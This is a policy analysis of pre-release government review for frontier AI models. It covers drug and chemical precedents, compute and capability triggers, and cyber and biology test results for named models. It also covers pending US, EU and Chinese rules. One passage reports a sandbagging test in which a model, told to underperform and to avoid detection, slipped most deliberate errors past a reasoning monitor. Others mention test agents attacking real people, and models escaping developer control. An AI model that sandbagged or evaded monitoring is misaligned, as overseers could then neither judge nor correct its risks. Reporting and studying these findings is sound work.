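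Long testing also doesn't catch everything. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 of the 528 new drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons. That is a small share, but these drugs had already been through clinical trials.

Stronger powers after approval don't necessarily bring problems to light sooner either. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA more power to require further studies and label changes once a drug was on sale. A review of 560 drugs found that the overall time to the first safety action did not change, though some actions came earlier, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. A government that wants to act quickly on AI will likewise need good ways to detect problems, as well as the power to act on them.

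### Ninety days for a new chemical

US chemical law is closer to the 30-day AI scheme, because it gives officials a fixed period to review a product before it reaches the market. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical, and the agency can extend this to 180 days. The company must submit the safety data it has, but the law does not require a standard set of tests first. EPA scientists therefore often have to estimate a new chemical's danger from what they know about similar ones.

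For its first 40 years, the law let a company go ahead by default if the EPA missed its 90-day deadline. Congress changed this in 2016, and the agency must now reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts. Since then, reviews have often run well past 90 days. The agency's shortage of time, which used to affect mainly the public, now also affects companies because they must wait for a decision.

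It is hard to tell how many dangerous chemicals either rule has stopped, because the harm can take decades to appear. But the law shows that a review period is of little use if officials have nothing to examine. AI testers have one advantage, because they can run a model and produce new evidence within days, whereas learning whether a chemical causes cancer can take years.

### How far is an AI model like a drug?

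In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine approval regulation, in which a company must run certain tests and can sell its product only if the government is satisfied with the results. They argue that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, and the possible harms are too uncertain to be given reliable probabilities. The dangers can also spread beyond the original user, and many different companies and people shape a model between its training and its use. Carpenter and Ezell still think that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could make approval more workable.

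Fable 5 shows why it is hard to define the product being approved. An approved drug remains the same molecule, but Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards more than once in the summer of 2026. Requiring new approval for every classifier could delay repairs that make a model safer, while requiring none could let the developer loosen safeguards after the government had approved them.

Clinical trials estimate how often a drug helps or harms patients like those who will take it. But the worst harms from AI would come from people who deliberately try to cause them and change their methods when one fails.

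AI developers also couldn't spend 12 years on a model that its successor will replace within three months, and the US government has no AI reviewer close to the FDA's size. KFF Health News reports that in 2008 the FDA expected to spend $680 million on reviewing new drugs, about half of it from company fees. CAISI gets $10 million a year. Charging AI developers fees would help fund reviews, but it might also bring the kind of deadline pressure that Carpenter blamed for unsafe approvals.

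In one respect, the case for checking first is stronger for AI than for drugs. A patient can discuss a drug's risks with a doctor and decide whether to take it, but a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack had no say in whether the developer released the model.

In 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, set off a political dispute by proposing drug-style review for AI models. The voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409 is far weaker than his proposal. The phrase "like a drug" combines two ideas that a government could adopt separately. One is that developers should have to show that a model is safe enough before selling it, and the other is that the process should be as long and expensive as a clinical trial. Most objections about cost and delay concern the length of the process, but a government could require proof of safety within a few weeks if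 it limited the review to a few severe dangers that testers know how to measure.

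## Which cyber and biological capabilities should trigger a government check?

A government can't spend 30 days checking every new model, so it needs a trigger, or rule, for deciding which models must be checked. A practical trigger works in stages. Officials use a simple screen to exclude almost all models, test the rest for dangerous abilities, and then judge whether each model's safeguards suit the way its developer plans to release it.

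### How a trigger works in stages

The usual screen is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and so does the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House. The European Union's threshold is 10^25, a tenth as many, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Compute is an attractive screen because developers can measure it and roughly estimate it before training starts, and because reaching the threshold requires expensive hardware.

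The amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of danger, though. As De Mooy points out, a developer can arrange its training to stay under the threshold, better algorithms can produce the same ability with less computing, and a small amount of further training can add abilities later. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, which is far below the American threshold and only just above the European one.

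OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for both cyber and biology, the first time its smaller, faster models had reached that level in any category. The AI Kill Switch Act screens models by cost rather than capability, starting at $100 million of computing. As computing gets cheaper, developers can run more operations before reaching that threshold, even as smaller training runs become more dangerous.

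Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. The order does not screen models by compute. It also does not mention biology, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

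Capability tests measure danger more directly, but a model may score low because it is deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that such findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of what Astra can do but only weak evidence of what it tends to do.

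High scores can mislead too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different, old one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol.

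The date of the test also matters, because a model could pass and be replaced a few weeks later by a more dangerous version with the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model, including the earlier version, had finished before.

The last stage is a judgment about safeguards and the form of release. OpenAI announced on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold, and released the model two days later. At first it reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A new jailbreak could prove such a judgment wrong. The judgment also applies to only one kind of release, so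 it would no longer hold if OpenAI published the weights.

### What counts as a dangerous cyber ability?

Testers measure whether a model can find software flaws, turn them into exploits (code that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner would not allow), and link many steps into a complete attack on a test network. Finding flaws is the weakest evidence of danger, because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do.

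OpenAI's High threshold covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

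GPT-5.6 Sol fell short in the browser tests mentioned earlier, which OpenAI ran on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. It struggled mainly with judging which leads deserved more work and with turning a crash into something an attacker could control.

Less than two months after Sol's public release, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. OpenAI's experts had told it to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working browser exploit in 29 hours, though the experts later found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. It exploited the operating system in less than 12 hours.

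Other tests show a similar jump between the two models:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
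| UK AISI's Zero Energy | Take over a well-defended simulated company network | None | All 11 completed runs |

Irregular's earlier assessment of Sol used a somewhat different set of FrontierCyber challenges. Mathur reports the Zero Energy count in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later took over the same network in as little as 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50.

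Even so, whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition is partly a matter of opinion. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's published examples of complete attacks cover one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many" systems. OpenAI seems to have reasoned that a model that can break into such well-protected software could break into plenty of other software. That is plausible, and applying the label wrongly is safer than withholding it wrongly, but a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued the opposite from much the same results.

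Help Net Security reports that AISI also had to turn off one of Windows' main security features in Zero Energy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is similarly careful about the result. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result neither proved that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation nor showed that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

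Critical may be too high a threshold for a government check. On ExploitBench, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol competitive with Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed officials in Washington in April. If the two were about equally capable overall, a check that began at Critical would not have covered Mythos Preview. High is probably too low, because even Luna, the smallest and cheapest GPT-5.6 model, reaches it.

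### What counts as a dangerous biological ability?

OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Its Critical threshold covers models that could enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole engineering process without a person. Anthropic similarly has a lower threshold for existing chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for new weapons. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

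To decide whether a model is High, OpenAI mainly tests whether it can troubleshoot laboratory work as well as an expert. These are GPT-6 Astra's results:

| Test | Cut-off | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on lab knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

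Astra refused so many of the questions on hands-on knowledge that its result depended on how refusals were scored. It missed the cut-off if they counted as wrong and passed comfortably if they counted as right. OpenAI used the higher figure, which makes sense for a safety test because a jailbreak might get the model to answer. OpenAI may retire two of the four tests because models are close to the highest scores the tests can measure.

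In the Critical tests, a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses. Astra missed the cut-off on all four, but the cut-offs are tentative. OpenAI says they were hard to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of them. The experiments are safer stand-ins for dangerous work, so a good score would not prove that a model could design a weapon. OpenAI has just replaced two older tests. In one of them, the name of a setting revealed that each question had a single right answer.

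Astra is much better than Sol at hacking but only slightly better at biology, if at all. Astra and Sol scored 55.8% and 55.5% on virology troubleshooting, and almost the same on one of the Critical tests. A single threshold for "dangerous models", or one based on training compute, would hide this difference.

These tests all measure a model's knowledge, but Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured what people could do with a model's help. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. The novices attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material.

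AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. About 5.2% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed it, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (roughly five). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this gap narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

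The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology questions do not translate directly into laboratory skill, but weaker evidence that today's models are safe. The models it tested are more than a year old, and so few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. It also included only novices. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI, thought the model could substantially help some people who already had skills, such as laboratory experts with little computing experience.

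OpenAI describes its High rating as a precaution that further laboratory studies could overturn. A government that used the lower threshold as its trigger would have to check almost every new flagship model and some cheap ones. If it used the higher threshold, it would so far have checked neither Mythos 5.2 nor any of OpenAI's models.

### What the differences mean for the length of a review

Cyber testing is fast once the tests exist. By contrast, Hong and colleagues ran their trial over a summer and published it the following February, after developers had released stronger models.

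Defenders can also use a model's cyber abilities to find and fix flaws. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if they can't be patched. Many organisations can't work that fast, so patches are only a partial answer, but each one permanently closes a way in. Biology has no equivalent that works within weeks, a point Leicht and Phillips-Robins made about vaccines and protective equipment. Withdrawing a model that helped to cause an epidemic would not undo the epidemic.

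Several weeks is a reasonable length for a cyber review. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It spent the next 25 days running more tests and strengthening the safeguards before reaching a firm conclusion. An outside reviewer might need longer to do the same work, because OpenAI had its own experts and tools and full access to the model.

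The executive order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", so the defenders who fix software may get no head start from the review itself.

An extra month of review would be too short for another laboratory trial and longer than reviewers need to ask a model a few hundred questions, so the greater danger in biology doesn't by itself justify a much longer review. It would be more useful to run laboratory studies continuously on recent models. When a new model arrived, reviewers could spend a few weeks checking whether it was clearly better than the last one studied and whether its biology classifiers worked. If they couldn't tell how dangerous it was, they could require the developer to keep the classifiers on and the weights private until a study was finished. Most users could use the model in the meantime.

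### A fixed level or uplift?

A fixed threshold is based on what a model can do, regardless of what else is available. OpenAI's Critical definition works this way, which makes it fairly easy to apply consistently. An uplift threshold measures how much the model adds to what attackers already have. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is closer to this approach, since it defines cyber risk in terms of lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing the damage they could do.

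Fixed capability thresholds go out of date quickly. AI Security Institute researchers found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. If a government had chosen those tasks as its trigger, it would soon have been reviewing one model after another for capabilities that rival models already had.

Measuring uplift avoids that waste, but like Anthropic's jailbreak scale, it can miss danger that grows in small steps. This can happen if reviewers compare each new model with the strongest one on sale. It is better to compare it with what attackers can use freely, mainly open-weight models and closed models with weak safeguards. That baseline rises quickly because open-weight models are only months behind the strongest models.

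The comparison should also include price. AISI put the cost of one long attack run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money. A test that records only the hardest task a model can complete would miss this kind of uplift.

The two approaches can work together. Testers could spend a few days comparing any model that reached High for cyber with the best models attackers can freely use. A full review would follow only if the model could do something clearly new, or if the testers couldn't rule that out. Mythos Preview would have needed a full review because it was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack. GPT-6 Astra would have needed one too, but GPT-5.6 Luna probably would not. GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to classify, since its typical run on Zero Energy cost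 $168, compared with $429 for its predecessor. Reviewers could reasonably give it a short check to see whether the lower cost had changed who could afford such attacks.

### Should the trigger be public?

The strongest reason for secrecy is that published tests stop working. Developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, as Astra's recall of an old browser flaw shows. A detailed list of what officials test for could also help a developer keep a model just below the threshold for a government check, or reveal to a foreign government which abilities U.S. officials worry about most.

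De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified but thinks a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether its model will need a review. US export controls have long worked this way, with officials publishing thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping their assessment methods secret. De Mooy wants the government to publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA's director makes the decision.

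The comparison with encryption is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in a key, and hacking ability has no such number. But a threshold in words is still useful. OpenAI published its definition of Critical and the main test results for Astra while withholding the names of the products it broke into and the methods it used. A government could also publish its definition and withhold such details. The order gives developers some warning by letting them ask officials about a model they are still building. A published definition would also let them plan before they had a model to ask about.

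Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to notice. If outsiders know neither the threshold nor the results, they can't tell whether reviewers treat similar models alike. De Mooy proposes publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These figures probably wouldn't help an attacker.

### Who should run the tests?

Developers know their models best, and OpenAI's decision on Astra is evidence that a company will sometimes apply its own threshold even when doing so slows its work. It delayed parts of the model's development and paused internal work that didn't meet the new security rules. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. If crossing the threshold triggered a mandatory government check, OpenAI would have more reason to interpret an ambiguous result as falling below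 it.

The NSA has expertise in hacking but much less in biology, so a check that covered both would need another tester. CAISI is the natural candidate, but Rosen and Covino point out in *After Mythos* that it lacks the legal authority and the money. They want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget, and to extend its work to the dangers of losing control of a model.

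Accidents can also interrupt government testing. The UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its agents attacked real people and organisations during a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. If testing had been mandatory and there had been only one tester, the government would have had to delay model releases or waive the tests.

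The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire a licensed private auditor within a year of the law passing and every six months after that. The head of CAISI could demand extra audits, for example after a major change to a model. Six months is a sensible interval for inspecting a company's procedures but far too long for checking individual models, since Anthropic's recent flagships have each been the newest in their line for less than three months. Private testers would fit better as a second opinion during the government's review. Officials should see the developer's results alongside those of outside testers, such as Irregular's failure to find a successful attack on a fully hardened target.

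### How should a threshold change over time?

AISI measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months. At the faster rate, models would handle tasks nearly six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI can no longer measure the best models well on these tasks, because the longest takes an expert only 12 hours.

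The draft federal bill would have CAISI's director recommend each year, starting by January 2028, whether to update the bill's definitions. Annual updates are too slow for the cyber tests. By the time OpenAI assessed Astra, it had already retired the tests it used for High. It had also retired VulnLMP, apparently the browser test that had ruled out Critical for Sol that summer. A law that named particular tests would have been out of date within two months. Legislators could instead define the dangerous ability in general terms and let the testers replace the tests whenever models become too capable for them.

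The compute threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, because the same ability will need fewer operations. The cyber threshold can rise once defenders have fixed the flaws that models at the old threshold could exploit. It should not rise just because many models have passed it, since attackers may now have those models too. Biological defences improve much more slowly, so the biological threshold should probably stay where it is for years, however many models cross it.

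## How would a mandatory government check work in law?

No US law requires developers to let the government test a model before they release it. Several bills would require this or let officials halt a model that looks dangerous. They differ most over who decides (the National Security Agency, the Commerce Secretary or a federal judge) and what happens when the time limit expires.

### The voluntary scheme since June

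The scheme in Executive Order 14409, which covers only cyber abilities, offers the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. The developer can also help officials choose those partners. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days instead of the 90 in the May draft.

The order's text in the Federal Register provides only that nothing in the section on model review authorises a mandatory licence or permit. Congress could still create one, and officials could still use their powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later with its export-control letter. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose review ran to 45 days could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit.

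Officials had 60 days to write the detailed framework and finished it by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the scheme a de facto licensing system. Conner also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction might help explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AISI in September, though nobody has shown a connection.

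Semafor's technology columnist is less troubled by the secrecy. He argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the scheme is mainly useful for giving the US government a head start on new cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a fair defence of secret tests, but it doesn't explain why the deadlines and the rules for extending them should also be secret.

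There is no public record of how many models officials have reviewed or how long the reviews took. The best-documented case is still GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released before the framework existed. De Mooy argues that this case exposed basic gaps in the order: when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension, and what happens when the period ends. She also notes that roughly 100 organisations have early access and that there are no published criteria for choosing them.

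The White House has since put more weight on companies checking themselves, through steps that do not require the government to clear a model. In the accord of September 29, six companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Mascellino. On December 3, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire their auditors by December 31 and aim to have their board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

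### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected to the voluntary approach in June. Gottheimer, in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, accepted that responsible companies would cooperate, as they had over Mythos, but argued that the government could not count on everyone doing so. On November 10 he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It is close to a mandatory version of the current scheme, with more kinds of danger added. MeriTalk describes the process:

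1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before releasing a covered model, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The developer does this again before deploying a substantially modified version.
3. The NSA examines whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
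4. The NSA has 30 days to finish and may take another 30. It can extend a review only once, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.
5. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it can deploy the model.
6. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

The fifth step makes the bill much stronger than a testing scheme. A recommendation to block one more type of request might take a developer two weeks to carry out, about as long as Anthropic needed for its new Fable 5 classifier. But if the NSA recommended making universal jailbreaks impossible, no developer could comply, so the recommendation would amount to a ban. The bill therefore needs a limit on what the NSA can recommend, such as a rule that each measure must be achievable and must address a danger found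 in the tests.

The default to release, which US chemical law also had before 2016, protects developers from an endless review. But an overstretched NSA could use the extension every time, or send a long list of cautious recommendations on the last day to avoid losing control of the release. The full 60 days would be longer than the 42 days that Claude Opus 4.7 spent as the newest model in its line.

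The review would not cover a model that escapes its developer's control, unless the NSA treated this as a cyber threat. Gottheimer and Lawler have separately proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways of tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

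An older proposal, U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, would instead set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. A developer that deployed an advanced system without meeting its duties under the bill would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

### Private assessors and emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let developers release models without waiting for approval. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, a developer would publish a report on a new model's risks by the time it deploys the model. The Commerce Secretary could step in if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

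A company's duties depend on its size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish these reports. If it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the plan. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire an "independent verification organisation", a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department.

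The assessor judges whether the company's precautions are good enough, not just whether the company follows its own plan. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and must send a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Commerce can order an extra assessment at any time. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, but cannot block a release.

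The Secretary's power is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of these:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
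- The model carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be crimes such as murder or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

An imminent catastrophic risk then means a risk that is "present or impending". But a risk can be present even if the disaster is years away or very unlikely. A Secretary could argue that any released model able to help with a serious cyberattack poses a present risk. The law would close this gap if it required evidence that the harm itself could happen soon.

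The procedure is much fuller than anything Anthropic got in June. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time. The order must describe the danger, any available fix and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. It can apply to particular users or uses, so the Secretary could restrict only hacking requests. A final order requires written findings of fact. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making new findings.

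However, courts cannot review a provisional order until it becomes final, unless the developer makes a constitutional claim. A developer can ask the Commerce Department for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary has 30 days to rule on the request. If Lutnick had served such an order on June 12, it could have lasted until July 27, whereas Fable 5 actually came back on July 1. The FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic better reasons for the shutdown and a clearer way to restore the model, but it could also have allowed a longer shutdown before a judge looked at the evidence.

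Anthropic might also have found its main defence less useful. The bill excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". This would cover a flaw described in a public database, but a flaw would not be excluded just because rival AI models could also find it. The rule stops each company's release from excusing the next one, but it makes it easier to restrict a model that adds very little to what attackers can already do.

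Under the bill, an emergency order would be the only lawful way for the government, including the President, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground. But this clause applies only if the government gives that risk as its reason. Lutnick's letter relied on the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would get the models, and a future Secretary could try the same argument to avoid the bill's procedure.

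### A power to block, or a judge who decides

Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises Reuters' account of the talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would also place a "duty of care" on developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a block in federal court.

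The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. No text was public in mid-September, so the draft is better evidence of what senior senators would consider than of how a review would work. Two leading Republicans were discussing a power to block releases, even though the June order had avoided one.

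Anthropic's draft bill, which it has shared with members of Congress, would greatly narrow the government's power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could act only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend it. The judge could halt the model only if it posed a near-term, foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

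The figures are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but "near-term" is a stricter test than "present". The list of dangers is shorter than the one in Amodei's June essay, which included automated AI research. Outside evaluators would regularly review developers and their models and have 72 hours to notify Commerce of an imminent danger.

Under ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks for one, sometimes without hearing the other side. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. On June 12, Commerce would have had to show a judge some evidence that Amazon's bypass could lead to harm on this scale. That would have been very difficult, based on what is publicly known. But judges have no special knowledge of AI and might defer to officials who cite classified evidence.

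The draft suits Anthropic, which has already lost two models because of an official's letter. The draft's threshold may also be too high to stop a danger that builds up through many smaller incidents. If a model helped criminals carry out 200 separate attacks costing $10 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but a judge might not count the attacks together. The FRONTIER Act has this problem more clearly because a single incident must meet its threshold.

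### The rules in Europe and China

The European Union already has binding rules for frontier models, but it does not require approval before release. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 training operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must reduce any "systemic" risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can then put the model on the market without waiting for the Commission to respond.

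Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to intervene after a model's release by demanding documents, evaluating the model itself, requiring the developer to reduce a serious risk, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to state its reasons and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond, though it can skip this step in an emergency. The company can then go to the EU's courts.

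This makes the launch date predictable because the developer controls it. But the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an investigation, and the power to demand access is new and largely untested.

China comes closer to requiring government approval before release. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, a company applies to the regulator's provincial office, which passes the application to the national office, and the company waits for approval before a full public launch. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year.

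China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which also apply to generative AI services, give officials 30 working days to register an algorithm once the paperwork is complete. The separate review of generative AI services has no such published deadline and often takes months, and the company has to wait until it is finished.

The Chinese review would be a poor template for catching cyber or biological dangers, because it mostly concerns what a chatbot may say. The technical standard calls for companies to test a model with at least 1,000 questions on subjects such as political content, discrimination and privacy, and to get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that only uses a model internally or offers it abroad.

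| Design | Who can stop a model | Grounds | Time limit | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, under the order itself | None | Up to 30 days | Not specified |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Cyber, chemical, biological or radiological danger | 30 days, plus 30 | Developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Order lapses |
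| Senate draft | Government, details unsettled | Model judged unsafe | Not settled | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term catastrophic risk from three sources | Up to the court | Up to the court |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of duties or serious systemic risk | No wait before release | Does not arise |
| China's registration | Cyberspace Administration | Failed security assessment | None published for the generative AI review | Developer waits |

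### What would make a review predictable?

A 30-day limit does little to prevent delay if officials control when the 30 days begin, because a reviewer can put off the start for weeks by declaring a submission incomplete. But if the clock starts when the developer hands over the model, the developer may leave out awkward information and hope that time runs out. A reasonable compromise would start the clock on submission, give the reviewer a few days to list anything missing, and pause it only until the developer supplied them.

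De Mooy would let the developer release the model when time ran out, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. This could combine parts of two bills. The NSA would have the 30 or 60 days in the American AI Security Act, and if it found something alarming at the end, the Commerce Secretary could use an emergency order like the one in the FRONTIER Act. The NSA would then have less reason to rush or to make recommendations just to keep a model off the market. Release by default carries a tolerable risk for a model that people can use only through the developer's servers, because the developer can still withdraw it.

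A missed deadline is much more serious for open weights, which nobody can recall once released. The August framework doesn't cover open models, and the FRONTIER Act requires only a new risk report by the time the weights are released. An emergency order would cover modified versions of the model but would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

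A better rule would let the developer offer a hosted version once the deadline passed but require it to withhold the weights until the review was finished. Moonshot chose a similar order of release for Kimi K3, but a US law could not easily impose it on a company in China. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. That would protect federal agencies but would not stop attackers from using those models.

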